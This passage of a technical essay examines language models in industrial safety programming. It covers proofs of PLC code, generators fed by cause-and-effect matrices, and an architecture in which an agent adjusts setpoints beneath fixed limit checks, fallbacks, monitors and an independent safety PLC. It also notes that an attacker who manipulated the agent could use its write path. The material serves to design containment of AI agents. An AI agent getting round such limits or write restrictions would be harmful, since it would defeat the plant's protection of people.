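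The grading counts an inconclusive result as a failure, so some programs fail regardless of their quality. The checker reached no conclusion on any of the 174 properties of programs with on-delay timers. The feed valve's program has no timer, but many shutdown programs do.

Engineers found defective properties in 43 of the 117 tasks on a first audit, and the researchers eventually revised 53 tasks. Some properties contradicted each other, some had the wrong constants, and some were true of every program. Checking programs against a property with the wrong constant would have rejected correct programs and accepted faulty ones. These were research tasks, not independently reviewed safety specifications, but they show that engineers can't take a ready-made set of properties on trust.

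Tu and colleagues also set 65 tasks inside complete plant projects. In one, a refinery controller had to use a setpoint of 500 when the flow was low and 2,500 when a transmitter failed, with the failure taking priority. The program from Agents4PLC compiled, but a later line overwrote the failure setpoint when both conditions held. This is the same kind of ordering mistake as in the feed valve example. SemaPLC's draft used 2,500 in both cases, but the agent found the error by forcing a low flow and corrected it.

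Across these project tasks, SemaPLC's programs matched the reference outputs 52% of the time on average, and 65% with GPT-5.5. Some failed because they never connected an output that the project needed. A proof about a single block would not reveal this, since the feed valve's logic could be correct while its result never reaches the valve. Engineers therefore have to check the complete program as well.

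### Proofs for 123 software libraries

Formal verification used to take so much work that it made sense to reserve it for a few critical programs. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and it had to patch some libraries before the proofs could succeed.

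This is strong evidence that proofs no longer need years of expert work for each program. Because the proofs concern compiled code, they also cover faults that the compiler introduces, which proofs about source code commonly miss.

The properties were narrow, however. For example, Anthropic reports proofs that test programs built from a library for RISC-V processors cannot crash with a memory error. The test programs do one thing at a time, and the proofs cover inputs only up to a set size. The proofs are much stronger evidence than running the same tests on a few thousand inputs, but they do not show that the library computes the right answers or that every program using it is safe.

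The faulty feed valve draft would pass a check of this kind because it never crashes or accesses the wrong memory, even though it opens the valve at 18 bar. Memory errors are also less of a concern in a limited variability language, which gives the programmer few ways to cause them. The result matters more for manufacturers that write firmware or library blocks in languages such as C, where a memory error could stop the controller from running a correct application program.

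### What IEC 61508 gives credit for

IEC 61508 has long accepted formal methods. The table of software verification techniques in the 2010 edition of part 3 makes no recommendation for or against formal proof at SIL 1, recommends it at SIL 2 and 3, and highly recommends it at SIL 4. A team that leaves out a highly recommended technique has to explain why. At SIL 2, the feed valve's engineers can choose a proof as one of their techniques but don't have to.

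IEC TS 61508-3-2:2024 adds requirements for using mathematical and logical techniques to establish "exact properties of software and its documentation". An exact property is one that an engineer can prove or disprove by logic, such as whether the program closes the valve on two high readings. The term excludes matters of judgment, such as whether a maintenance engineer will find the diagram easy to follow. The documentation includes the specification, and if that is precise, engineers can also prove things about it, for instance that two of its requirements never conflict. The document is a technical specification and lacks the standing of a full international standard, but it gives an engineer and an assessor a common basis for judging a proof, which helps when the assessor has rarely seen one.

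A proof also helps with the rules for tools. A sound check of every input sequence is a better "effective measure" against a language model's mistakes than a reviewer's signature. Under the draft scheme for the third edition, the check would support the claim that engineers detect the model's errors on its direct output, at least when those errors break a stated property. The model checker would itself be a T2 tool, so engineers would have to justify their choice of checker. That is more manageable than qualifying a language model, because a checker has a definite specification that makes its answer either right or wrong.

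A proof is still only part of a safety case. Wei and colleagues describe FORGE's results as evidence toward one and say that certification also needs process evidence, tool qualification, validation of the requirements, independence, configuration management and a review of the whole argument. For the feed valve, somebody has to confirm that 16 bar is the right limit and that the transmitters span 25 bar. Someone who did not write the properties has to review them. The team has to show that the program in the controller is the version that the checker examined. SemaPLC's rule of cancelling every result after an edit is a sensible model for this. Testers also have to measure how long the real valve takes to close, because the property concerns only a value in the controller's memory.

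Ladkin's objection that the documents are missing therefore still applies to a program that comes with only a proof. But the proof changes what the people in the process have to read. Kleppmann expects the difficulty to move to writing the specification. For the feed valve, reviewers would study two or three properties instead of a dozen lines of code, which saves them very little. They could save much more on a plant-wide shutdown system, if its safety requirements divide into properties short enough for a person to judge.

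## The view that models should only fill in restricted designs

Besides using proofs, engineers can reduce how much generated code reviewers must read by having the model write much less. On this view, a language model fills in something small enough for a person to check, such as a table of causes and effects, or a list of approved function blocks and the connections between them. An ordinary program then turns this into code, always producing the same code from the same input. Engineers can qualify that code generator as a tool because, unlike a language model, it has a definite specification.

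Such generators are much older than language models, and only the idea of having a model fill in their input is new. *Siemens Releases Software Engineering Tool for Cause/Effect Diagramming* traces the company's Safety Matrix, which configures safety controllers from a table, to a 1999 safety PLC.

### Why restricted languages have lighter rules

In a full variability language such as C, a programmer can write almost anything, not just combine predefined functions. *Safety-related application software for machinery* (Huelke, Becker and Eggeling, 2024), a guide from the German accident insurers, explains why the machinery standard ISO 13849-1 treats such languages more strictly than limited variability ones. Programs in a full variability language are more likely to contain systematic errors, so an application program in C has to meet the same requirements as a manufacturer's firmware. The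 manufacturer of a safety PLC has also already settled the software architecture through the operating system and programming software, so a machine builder can skip the architecture phase and the hardware integration tests that go with it.

IEC 61508 assessors work on the same basis. According to the template from CASS (2023), a conformity assessment scheme for the standard, full variability languages require "much greater effort" and much more rigorous verification. Neuron Automation's *Recommendations for LVL-workflow* lets users of the company's programming software skip separate module and integration test phases if the application is simple enough.

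The controller limits the choice further. For safety programs, Siemens' software imports only ladder and function block diagrams, so an engineer would have to redraw the Structured Text draft for the feed valve. Other safety PLCs accept a restricted form of Structured Text. DGUV's *Der SOFTEMA Code-Visualisierer* (2026) describes a tool that offers both diagrams and restricted Structured Text because controllers differ in what they accept.

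The draft third edition of IEC 61508-3 may make the distinction finer. Its Annex G, which is guidance, has separate headings for configuring and for programming a system, and for fixed, limited and open functionality (IEC, 2025). Drawing rungs is programming, but filling in a table looks more like configuration.

### The feed valve in a cause-and-effect matrix

A cause-and-effect matrix has a row for each cause, usually a sensor signal, and a column for each effect, such as closing a valve. The entry where a row and a column cross defines how the cause triggers the effect. Germinario and colleagues at CERN use these entries:

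| Entry | When the effect occurs |
|---|---|
| X | The cause is active |
| N | The cause is inactive |
| A1 | All causes marked A1 are active together |
| NA1 | As A1, but this cause must be inactive |
| TON(20) | The cause has been active for more than 20 seconds |
| TOF(20) | The cause is active, or was within the last 20 seconds |

If a column contains several entries, any one of them is enough. The two-out-of-three vote for the feed valve therefore looks like this:

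| Cause | Close feed valve |
|---|---|
| Transmitter 1 above 6,400 or faulty | A1, A2 |
| Transmitter 2 above 6,400 or faulty | A1, A3 |
| Transmitter 3 above 6,400 or faulty | A2, A3 |

Each label marks one pair of transmitters, so any two high readings complete a pair and close the valve. If the controller's library has a certified voting block, the vote can happen before the matrix, which then needs only one row:

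| Cause | Close feed valve |
|---|---|
| At least two of three transmitters above 6,400 or faulty | X |

A reviewer who knows the notation can check either version in a minute. If all three cells of the longer table contained only A1, the valve would close only when all three transmitters read high. If all three cells contained X, one transmitter stuck high would shut the plant down.

Neither version covers the whole requirement. The number 6,400 depends on the transmitters' span, which the matrix doesn't show. CERN's matrices are also meant for logic without memory, so they have no entry for "keep it closed until an operator presses reset". Engineers need a separate block to store the trip, and they have to choose one in which high pressure overrides the reset button. The mistake in the Structured Text draft was in this part of the program.

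The IFA, the German accident insurers' research institute, uses a similar matrix for one part of a safety program. Huelke and colleagues divide the program into input, processing and output stages. The matrix specifies the processing, while the inputs and outputs consist mostly of known library blocks. Bohlscheid (2025) writes in *SOFTEMA* that the method works only for purely Boolean logic, so the comparison with 6,400 belongs in the input stage. The project that developed the method also tried state machines and checklists, but machine builders preferred tables, which many already used to document their safety software.

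### From matrix to ladder diagram at CERN

CERN's generator contains no language model. Germinario and colleagues describe a workflow with these steps:

1. An engineer fills in the matrix in SISpec, a prototype editor that checks the syntax and looks for specification errors.
2. A Python program reads the matrix and builds an intermediate model, which describes a ladder program independently of any manufacturer's file format.
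3. The program translates the intermediate model into a file for Siemens' programming software.
4. The Siemens software compiles the file as a safety program and loads it into the controller.

The translation is almost mechanical. Causes that must be active together become contacts in series, and alternative causes become parallel branches. The feed valve's vote would become three parallel branches with two contacts each. The intermediate model makes the generator easier to extend, because supporting three kinds of specification and three PLC languages takes six translations instead of nine.

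The workflow also derives test cases and formal properties from the matrix. Testers run the test cases, and the verification tool PLCverif checks the ladder program against the properties. Germinario and colleagues rely on these checks because they consider certification of the generator too "extensive and expensive" and had no plans for it in 2023.

They tried the generator on the specification for a safety system at a test facility for superconducting magnets. The specification has 19 matrices and more than 350 variables, and the generator produced 19 function blocks from it. The trial shows that the generator can handle a specification of realistic size, but it provides no operating record because CERN planned to install the result in a later upgrade.

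If CERN put a language model in front of the generator to read the written requirement and fill in the matrix, the later steps would stay the same. Once an engineer had approved the matrix, the model's tendency to give different answers to the same request would no longer matter. The model would still be a T3 tool on a literal reading, but engineers could check its output directly, which is the easiest case under the draft Annex H.

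The tests and properties would not catch the model's mistakes. If the model put A1 in all three cells, the generator would produce a ladder diagram, test cases and properties that all require three high readings, and every check would pass. Someone would have to work out the expected results from the requirement itself, for example with the 108-row table described earlier.

### Spec2Control

The automation company ABB has built a system in which a model selects and connects library blocks. *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, which starts from control narratives. These are prose documents in which a plant's designers describe how it should behave, and they can be over 500 pages long. The system splits a narrative into sections, and for each one GPT-5 picks the block types and a standard control strategy. It then connects the blocks, sets their parameters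 and adds alarms and interlocks, which stop one device when another reaches a certain state. Ordinary code converts the result into a function block diagram and arranges it on the page.

The model writes in a compact text notation and never has to draw diagrams. This avoids a difficulty Ed Marszal raises in a podcast from the safety consultancy Kenexis. Marszal notes that language models work best with plain text, while limited variability languages are mostly visual. Marszal still expects Claude Code to program safety PLCs very well, but has not tried it.

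Koziolek and colleagues tested the system on 65 sections from 10 narratives for plants including a refinery, a steelworks, a paper mill and a wastewater treatment works. Customers' documents are confidential, so a language model wrote the narratives from textbooks and plant drawings, and control engineers checked them for realism. The researchers compared the system's output with reference diagrams that experts had reviewed.

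| Item compared | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Choice of control strategy | 100% |
| Blocks needed for the strategy | 99.6% |
| Connections needed for the strategy | 98.6% |
| Alarm settings | 97.1% (168 of 173) |

The model left out the block for a control valve in the paper mill, among other errors, and fed a valve's position signal back into a controller where it didn't belong. In the five faulty alarm settings, it either missed a value in the narrative or made one up. At that rate, a plant with 100 alarm limits would have about three wrong.

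These scores exclude "glue logic", Koziolek and colleagues' term for the Boolean expressions, timers and arithmetic between the main blocks, because engineers can write it correctly in many ways. A shutdown function consists largely of such logic. The researchers found on inspection that the model had turned written interlocks into correct Boolean expressions. But when their small test library made a safety feature hard to build, such as a permitted range for a level, the model sometimes invented its own logic or omitted the feature. They did not test the diagrams in simulation.

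None of the results concern safety functions in the sense of IEC 61508. The narratives do contain protective interlocks, such as one that allows acid into a reactor only while the level is between 20% and 90%. But the researchers assigned no SIL to any of the logic and did not run it on a safety PLC, so the study is evidence about ordinary control. They also tried the system on several commercial projects and report similar quality for self-contained sections, but give no figures.

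The paper's labour saving of 94 to 96% is an estimate. The researchers allowed 5 minutes to correct obvious errors in a generated diagram. They estimated that reviewing its logic takes a median of 42.8 minutes and assumed that drawing a diagram by hand takes two to three times as long. They left the review out of the comparison because both methods need it. Including the review, an engineer would spend about 48 minutes per section instead of 128 to 171, a saving of 63 to 72%. That is still large, and the model's fee was only about 63 cents per section. A safety project would save less because it would still need documents, independent review and testing.

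### Wrong tables and later changes

If the table is wrong, even a perfect generator will reproduce its errors in the code. This objection is serious because, according to Huelke and colleagues, safety-critical errors mainly enter during specification, design and later modification rather than coding. If that is right, a perfect generator removes the less important errors, and a model that fills in the table works in a phase where mistakes are more dangerous.

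Supporters can reply that a table makes specification errors easier to find. Huelke and colleagues argue that prose specifications easily lead to omissions, contradictions and misreadings, whereas software can check some things about a table automatically. Software could, for example, list every sensor that triggers nothing and every valve that nothing closes. The IFA's matrix also serves as the test plan, with extra lines for further tests.

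A generator also helps with later changes. IFA's *Development of a code generator for SOFTEMA* warns that programmers who have to copy each change into the code by hand may stop updating the matrix to save time. With a generator, they change the program by changing the matrix.

The reply works only if someone other than the model understands the table. Huelke and colleagues suggest that at performance level c, programmers may write the specification and cross-check it themselves. At level e, they suggest that the software project manager might write it and the programmer might review it with an independent person, such as the hardware engineer. A hardware engineer is a good choice for the feed valve because they are the person most likely to know that the transmitters span 25 bar. But the reviewer would need to see the span and the scaled limit next to the matrix.

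### Logic that no library holds

Some safety functions don't fit a Boolean table. A burner has to go through a fixed start-up sequence, and other functions need calculations or several operating modes. Engineers could let the model write the missing logic freely, as it sometimes did in Spec2Control, but they would then lose the benefit of the restriction for the functions that are hardest to design.

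A better answer is to write the missing block once, under stricter rules, and add it to the library. The IFA method allows blocks developed in-house, and Huelke and colleagues note that engineers use state machines to specify complex library blocks. IEC 61511 sets conditions for reuse, which Marszal explains in another Kenexis episode. A block written in a full variability language needs evidence of compliance with IEC 61508, but one written in ladder logic can rely on a record of prior use. Engineers also have to show that a block's unneeded functions will do no harm.

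Having models only fill in restricted designs works well if many plants need the same block. For logic that only one plant will ever use, engineers do all the work of building a library block but never reuse it. They might do better to have a model draft the block and then prove its properties.

### Trust in the generator

The generator is a T3 tool, and a fault in it could affect every plant that uses it. The CASS template lists ways to deal with such faults, including limiting engineers to certain functions of the tool, checking its output and using a different tool for the same purpose. The IFA developed its generator with redundancy and diversity but still wants an outside institute to validate the method, because how much validation users must do depends on the quality of the tool.

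Framatome's toolchain for nuclear reactor protection is an advanced example of this approach. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (Berard and Kreckel, 2026) describes an editor in which engineers draw a diagram by connecting more than 100 types of qualified function block. A generator turns the diagram into C, and a separate verifier checks that both have the same blocks, connections and input and output signals. It also checks that the code runs each block before any block that uses its result in the same cycle. For the feed valve, the comparisons would have to run before the vote, and the vote before the block that stores the trip.

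The verifier shares no source code with the generator, so one programming mistake is unlikely to affect both. CERN's checks lack this separation if the same code reads the matrix for both the ladder diagram and the properties. CompCert, the compiler with a machine-checked proof, translates the C into machine code only after the verifier succeeds. Engineers are not allowed to intervene after drawing the diagram.

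Few plant owners could build such a toolchain, but they can buy a certified generator. TÜV certified Siemens' Safety Matrix up to SIL 3, according to innovations-report. Each matrix can hold 128 causes, 128 effects and 1,024 entries (Siemens), far more than the feed valve needs. Few programming environments for safety PLCs can import files from the IFA's free generator, so DGUV offers the visualiser, which displays the logic for engineers to transfer themselves. They can copy and paste Structured Text, but they have to redraw a function block diagram by hand, and a reviewer then has to compare the drawing with the original.

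## The view that language models belong outside the safety function

Code generators, reviews and proofs all rely on a finished program that stays the same until someone changes it. An agent that acts on a running plant constantly makes new decisions, so engineers cannot check them in advance. Some would therefore let a language model help run the process but keep it out of the safety function. The agent could choose set points (the target values for ordinary controllers), respond to faults or even rewrite ordinary control code, as long as a separate, conventional safety system can always override it.

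The main advantage is that nobody has to certify the model. If a safety PLC closes the feed valve at 16 bar whatever the model does, the assessor can judge that PLC and its program as in any other plant. International guidance allows for this arrangement. TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, covers conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and BSI lists the same use in the scope of the TS 22440 series. However, TR 5469 still places such a model at usage level C, because it can change how often the safety function has to act.

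### From the agent's request to the valve

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulates a plant built this way. A reactor turns isopropanol into acetone and hydrogen, and a distillation column separates the liquids. Eight conventional controllers run the process, and 11 interlocks protect it. Each command begins as a request from a conventional controller. The agent may change the request, an interlock may then override it, and the equipment finally carries it out within its physical limits.

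The vessel with the feed valve could use the same order of authority:

1. **Basic control.** An ordinary PLC reads its own pressure transmitter and moves a control valve to hold the vessel at 12 bar. It needs no agent to do this.
2. **Agent.** The agent reads plant data and may request a set point between 11 and 13 bar.
3. **Limit check.** Fixed code in the PLC rejects any request outside that range. A limit that appears only in the model's prompt is weaker, because models sometimes fail to follow instructions.
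4. **Fallback.** If no valid request arrives for five minutes, or the pressure passes 14 bar, the PLC ignores the agent and returns to 12 bar.
5. **Safety layer.** The safety PLC reads three other transmitters and closes the feed valve, which is separate from the control valve, at 16 bar. The agent can see its status but has no connection for writing to it.

The agent in OperAItor has a similarly narrow interface. It can change set points and the feed rate, start a standby pump and operate some auxiliary equipment, and each plan can contain at most three commands. It cannot retune the controllers, move a trip limit or bypass an interlock, but it may ask to reset some interlocks once the process has recovered. The feed valve's requirement rules that out, because it reserves the reset for an operator.

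Limiting the agent's requests does not alone keep the process safe. A vessel takes time to respond, so TR 5469 advises that a monitor hand over to the back-up controller while that controller can still reach a safe state. Suppose the pressure is rising by 0.5 bar a minute and the back-up controller needs three minutes to stop the rise. It must take over before the pressure reaches 14.5 bar to keep it below 16, so switching at 14 leaves one minute to spare. TR 5469 also warns that simple limits can be so tight that the AI no longer adds anything. An agent confined to set points between 11.9 and 12.1 bar would have little left to optimise.

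### Why the safety layer needs its own sensors, code and author

In one of OperAItor's faults, the reactor's pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low. The normal pressure is 3.0 bar, so a controller that holds the reading at 3.0 would let the real pressure rise to 4.2. The first pressure interlock acts at a real pressure of 4.0 bar, because it doesn't use the faulty reading. If it shared the controller's sensor, it would not act until the real pressure reached 5.2 bar.

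This arrangement looks better in the simulation than it would in a real plant, because the simulated interlocks receive the exact physical state, while real safety transmitters can fail too. The simulation also shows a problem with sharing a valve between the two layers. The same interlock opens the vent that the ordinary controller uses, and in another fault that vent can open only to 20%, even when the interlock correctly commands it to open. Partly for this reason, the simulated plant has a separate blowdown valve. The vessel also needs a feed valve that the ordinary controller does not use.

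Shared code creates a more direct problem, because an agent that can rewrite a program in the same controller that stores the feed valve's trip could clear the trip with one misplaced assignment. Separate hardware prevents this and also keeps a long control program from delaying the safety program's scan.

Shared authorship is harder to notice. Suppose the agent wrote both programs and took the transmitters' span as 0 to 20 bar instead of 0 to 25. The control program would hold the pressure at 60% of full signal, which is really 15 bar instead of the intended 12. The safety program would trip at 80%, which is really 20 bar instead of the intended 16. This one wrong number would put normal operation within 1 bar of the limit and the trip 4 bar above it. The safety function would fail every time the pressure peaked between 16 and 20 bar, so any calculation that treats the two layers as independent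 would be badly wrong.

Having a different model write the safety program would help only partly, because Ron and colleagues' agents often made the same mistakes. The strict form of this view therefore requires people to write the safety program. A looser form would accept a generated program if people established the plant facts and the expected test results themselves.

### How an agent that causes more trips raises the risk

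Even with complete separation, the agent affects how often the plant relies on the safety function. If each demand has the same chance of failure, the rate of dangerous events is the demand rate multiplied by that chance. For a function that fails on 1 demand in 1,000, an agent that raises the demand rate from one in ten years to one a month raises the rate of dangerous events from one in 10,000 years to about one in 83 years.

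| Demands | Demands per year | Dangerous events per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| One a month | 12 | 0.012 | 83 years |

Dangerous events have become 120 times as frequent, even though the safety function is unchanged. The function also now faces more than about one demand a year, so it no longer qualifies as low-demand, and engineers must reassess it in dangerous failures per hour.

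The reassessment is more than paperwork, because the simple multiplication doesn't suit every kind of failure. Suppose first that all the failures are hidden hardware faults, which testers look for once a year. If such faults arise at a rate λ and the tests are a time *T* apart, the average probability of failure on demand is about

λ*T*/2.

A probability of 0.001 with yearly tests means λ is 0.002 per year, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is in the SIL 2 band. With monthly demands, nearly every hidden fault causes a dangerous event before the next test finds it. But each fault causes only one event if someone then repairs it, so the plant has about 0.002 events a year, which is 20 times the original figure instead of 120 times.

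With a programming error that shows up on 1 demand in 1,000, however, every extra demand is another chance to meet its triggering conditions, so the figure of 0.012 still applies. The agent could also change which conditions are common. If it alters the feed rate more abruptly than an operator would, the pressure may rise faster than in any test. The results of any earlier statistical test would then no longer apply, because the demands would differ from those tested.

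Engineers could limit how many demands the agent places on the safety function. If the plant has 0.1 demands a year without the agent, the agent can add up to 0.9 a year and keep the function in low-demand operation. Showing with 95% confidence that it stays within that limit takes about 3/0.9, or 3.3, years without a trip caused by the agent, and a new model version restarts the count. Designing the safety function for frequent demands from the start would usually be easier, but each trip would still stop production and force the operators to carry out a restart.

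This argument also covers only hazards that the engineers have identified. They choose safety functions by asking what could plausibly go wrong, and their answers assume that the people and programs running the plant behave in certain ways. An agent could combine permitted actions in a way that nobody considered. The hazard analysis therefore has to treat the agent as a possible cause of each hazard, even though the agent is not part of the safety function.

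### Fault recovery in the simulated acetone plant

An agent can prevent demands on the safety function as well as cause them. Vyas and Mercangöz ran 20 scenarios with one to three faults each, such as a failed pump or a heater stuck at full power. Without an agent, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop, which cost $399,000 in total under the researchers' assumptions. With GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B as the agent, and a check on each proposed action, 5 to 8 scenarios ended in a stop, and the plant recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of the loss. These are small models, so stronger ones might do better.

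The researchers compared several ways to check an action the agent proposed. One used a second call to the same model to judge the proposal. Another ran a copy of the simulated plant for 30 minutes to show the consequences. A third used fixed rules, which required the agent to have authority for the action in the plant's current state and to support its proposal with measurements from a trusted log rather than the model's own diagnosis.

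The choice of check mattered for the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B. It had 13 stops with no such check, 7 with the fixed rules and 15 with the model as judge. The two extra stops with the judge could be chance, since there were only 20 scenarios, but there is no sign that the judge helped. Fixed rules are also easier to defend to an assessor, because engineers can test them like any other program.

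The results are less directly useful for estimating a demand rate than they look. Every scenario contained a fault, so they don't show how often an agent would trip a healthy plant. Five of the 11 interlocks can act without stopping the plant, so counting stops misses some demands. The simulated copy matched the plant exactly, whereas a real plant's model would contain errors. The plant's clock also stopped while the agent was deciding. In four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, the researchers found no single permitted action that would have led to recovery, so the plant depended on its interlocks.

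### Control loops and response times

Vyas, Mercangöz and their co-workers had already tested agents on simpler equipment. In *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2024), models switched a small laboratory heater on and off for 40 minutes. *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) used two heaters, with a fan cooling one of them throughout, and compared GPT-3.5 with a conventional PID controller. A PID controller calculates its output from the current error, the accumulated past error and the error's rate of change. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) moved to fault recovery on a simulated mixing unit and a simulated stirred-tank reactor.

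| Study | Plant and task | Result | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vyas and Mercangöz, 2024 | Real heater; keep between 25 and 27 °C | GPT-4o chose correctly 99.8% of the time after corrections; temperature outside the range 49% of the time | About 4 seconds |
| Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025 | Two real heaters; hold an average temperature | Average error of 1.03 degrees with GPT-3.5 and 0.76 with PID | 34 seconds on average, 73 at most |
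| Vyas and colleagues, 2026 | Simulated mixing unit and reactor; recover from faults | Agents with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini could find valid recovery decisions | Within the time each process allowed |
| Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026 | Simulated reactor and column; recover from 20 fault scenarios | 5 to 8 plant stops with checked agents on three models, 18 without an agent | Plant clock paused |

The first experiment shows how a correct decision can arrive too late. After corrections, GPT-4 chose correctly 96% of the time, but it decided only about every 19 seconds, and the temperature was outside the range 56% of the time. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 90% of the time but kept the temperature closest to the middle of the range. The heater also stayed on until the temperature had passed 27 °C, so the temperature would have been outside the range some of the time even with perfect switching.

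In the second experiment, the heaters kept running while the model generated its answer. By the time it revised a rejected proposal, the readings it had used were out of date, which led to more corrections and longer delays. Some answers were also physically wrong. One answer split the power equally between the heaters although one heater was already hotter, and another ignored heat loss. In one comparison, the model's predicted temperature was 3.3 degrees too high after 30 seconds. Vyas and Mercangöz conclude that PID remains the best choice where delays matter and that agents should start as advisers.

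Agents did better when they only had to plan a route between named operating states. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found a valid route in every randomly generated test, with up to five corrections, in about two to four seconds. An ordinary search algorithm would also find such a route every time, so the test is better evidence that the models have progressed than that they are needed.

The heater agent took 34 seconds on average. If pressure in the vessel rose by 0.1 bar a second, it would go from 13 bar to more than 16 in that time. A safety PLC completes its scan in a fraction of a second. A faster model would help, but the response time of a hosted model also depends on its supplier's computers and the network. Short trials are also weak evidence of reliability. If an agent succeeded in all 30 runs of a trial, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in ten at 95% confidence,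 whereas SIL 2 allows at most one failure in a hundred demands.

Small models trained for one task could reduce the delay. *Closed-Loop Control with Rule-Aligned Small Language Models and Multi-Agent Self-Correction* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model for temperature control. Before training, it was right only 39.5% of the time. The trained version needed more corrections than GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3 but took less time overall. The researchers used a conventional rule-based controller as the upper bound for consistency, which is a reason to choose that controller when rules can describe the whole task. The performance of general models also varied notably in *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026), where they had to give the right command for each of 100 events on a modular production system.

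Findings from robotics suggest a similar role for the model. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, models mostly fail when they have to control a robot's joints directly, but they can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that has already learned to move the robot. In a process plant, the equivalent is having the model choose a set point for a PID controller.

### What CISA and its partners advise

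Nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), support keeping language models out of safety decisions. Their joint guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), covers the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information.

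That sentence applies directly to an agent that decides when to close the feed valve. It doesn't settle whether a model may draft a ladder diagram that people check before the plant uses it, because the safety PLC then makes that decision by fixed rules.

When AI controls a process but makes no safety decisions, CISA and its partners recommend limiting its active control without a human in the loop. They also want every AI-enabled process to be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation, as the vessel's fallback does. Manual operation requires people who can still run the plant, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI may erode the skills to do so. Human approval also has limits, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

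The agencies prefer designs in which the plant sends data out to the AI without giving it lasting access to the control network. This works for an AI that only gives advice, but an agent that writes set points needs a path back into the plant, and an attacker who manipulated the agent could use the same path. This is a further reason to give the agent no write access to the safety PLC. The guidance is voluntary, but a plant owner who departs from it would need a good explanation for an assessor who had read it.

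### When the agent loads new code

The objection is stronger to an agent that rewrites the control program and loads it while the plant runs than to one that changes a set point and leaves the program as it was. Under IEC 61508, a change to safety software is a modification, so engineers have to analyse what it could affect, repeat the necessary verification and keep a record. An assessor's acceptance of the earlier program does not cover the version that the agent loads.

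If the agent changes only ordinary control code, the safety program remains as it was when assessed. But the required SIL depends on an estimate of how often the control code lets the pressure reach 16 bar, and rewriting that code could make the estimate wrong. Someone therefore has to review the change even though it lies outside the safety function.

Loading a new version can also introduce a fault that neither version contains. In the feed valve's program, the stored value `Trip` starts as false. Suppose the valve has closed, the pressure has fallen back to 12 bar and the operator has not yet pressed reset. If loading the new version returns the stored values to their starting state, the valve opens by itself. A model checker could prove both versions correct from their normal start and still miss this fault, because it arises in the change from one to the other.

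The simplest answer is to have engineers approve the possible changes in advance. They could, for example, verify three control programs and the transitions between them, then let the agent choose which to run, much as it chooses a set point from an assessed range. The agent could not respond to a situation that none of the programs covers, so the plant would lose some of the flexibility that made the agent attractive.

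Automatic verification before each load would preserve more of it. A plant would need to link the evidence to the delivered program, as Tu and colleagues did in their code-writing agent. For many changes, a checker could repeat a proof in time, but it checks only the properties that someone has specified. An impact analysis also covers whether the alarms, operating instructions and tests still suit the new program, and people still have to do much of that work.

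*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) proposes runtime monitoring as another answer. A runtime monitor compares what a system does with a formal rule and can intervene when the system is about to break it. Engineers don't need to understand the model's internal workings, provided the monitor can observe the relevant behaviour. Ferrando argues that for monitoring to support certification, the standards would have to accept evidence gathered during operation as well as the traditional evidence gathered beforehand. For AI that updates control logic, CISA and its partners similarly recommend safety thresholds, alternative sensors and points at which a person can step in.

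Monitoring works well for ordinary control code because the vessel's safety PLC already acts as a monitor. Monitoring helps much less if the agent rewrites the safety program itself. A monitor that could catch every dangerous mistake in that program would have to read the transmitters and close the feed valve at 16 bar. The monitor would then be the safety function, and engineers would have to get its fixed program through the assessment.

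## What errors have been found in generated control code

The frequency and kinds of errors in a model's drafts determine how much reviews, proofs and separate safety layers have to catch. Researchers have measured both for ordinary control programs, mostly in Structured Text. None of them ran the programs on a safety PLC, so their results are a better guide to the kinds of errors to expect in the feed valve's program than to their frequency.

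### Error rates from GPT-4 to GPT-5.5

*Generating PLC Code with Universal Large Language Models* (Tran, Zhang et al., 2024) tested six models on 21 programming tasks, only one of which was an interlock. Each model wrote three programs per task, and a developer ran them in Codesys, a widely used PLC programming environment. GPT-4 got 28 of its 63 programs right and GPT-3.5 got 11. When the prompts named the variables and warned against common errors, the scores rose to 36 and 22. Most mistakes were in the syntax. The models wrote `ELSE IF` where the language requires `ELSIF` and called print functions that PLCs don't have.

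Safety PLCs mostly use ladder and function block diagrams, for which there is much less evidence. In *Converting IEC 61131-3 LD into SFC Using Large Language Model*, Zhang and de Sousa (2025) report that in their earlier experiments models interpreted sequential function charts better than ladder diagrams, which they attribute to the charts' simpler structure. They then had GPT-4o-mini convert ladder programs into charts, using text versions of both. A conversion counted as correct if it compiled and had the same structure as the original chart. With a few examples in the prompt, the model converted 14 of 100 programs correctly. After extra training on 100 examples, it converted 79 correctly, and up to 91 on a simpler set. But software had generated all the programs at random, without actions or input and output variables, so they were far simpler than real ones.

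Function block diagrams also seem to be hard for language models. *Generation of PLC Code using Large Language Models*, a comparative study from TU Dresden, found them more error-prone than Structured Text because the model has to keep many references and connections consistent in an XML file. In *DSL-Bench*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested seven mostly small open models on 18 specialised languages, including Structured Text. Differences between languages accounted for 77% of the variation in correctness, and differences between models for only 8%. A good score in Structured Text is therefore weak evidence that the same model will do well with ladder diagrams.

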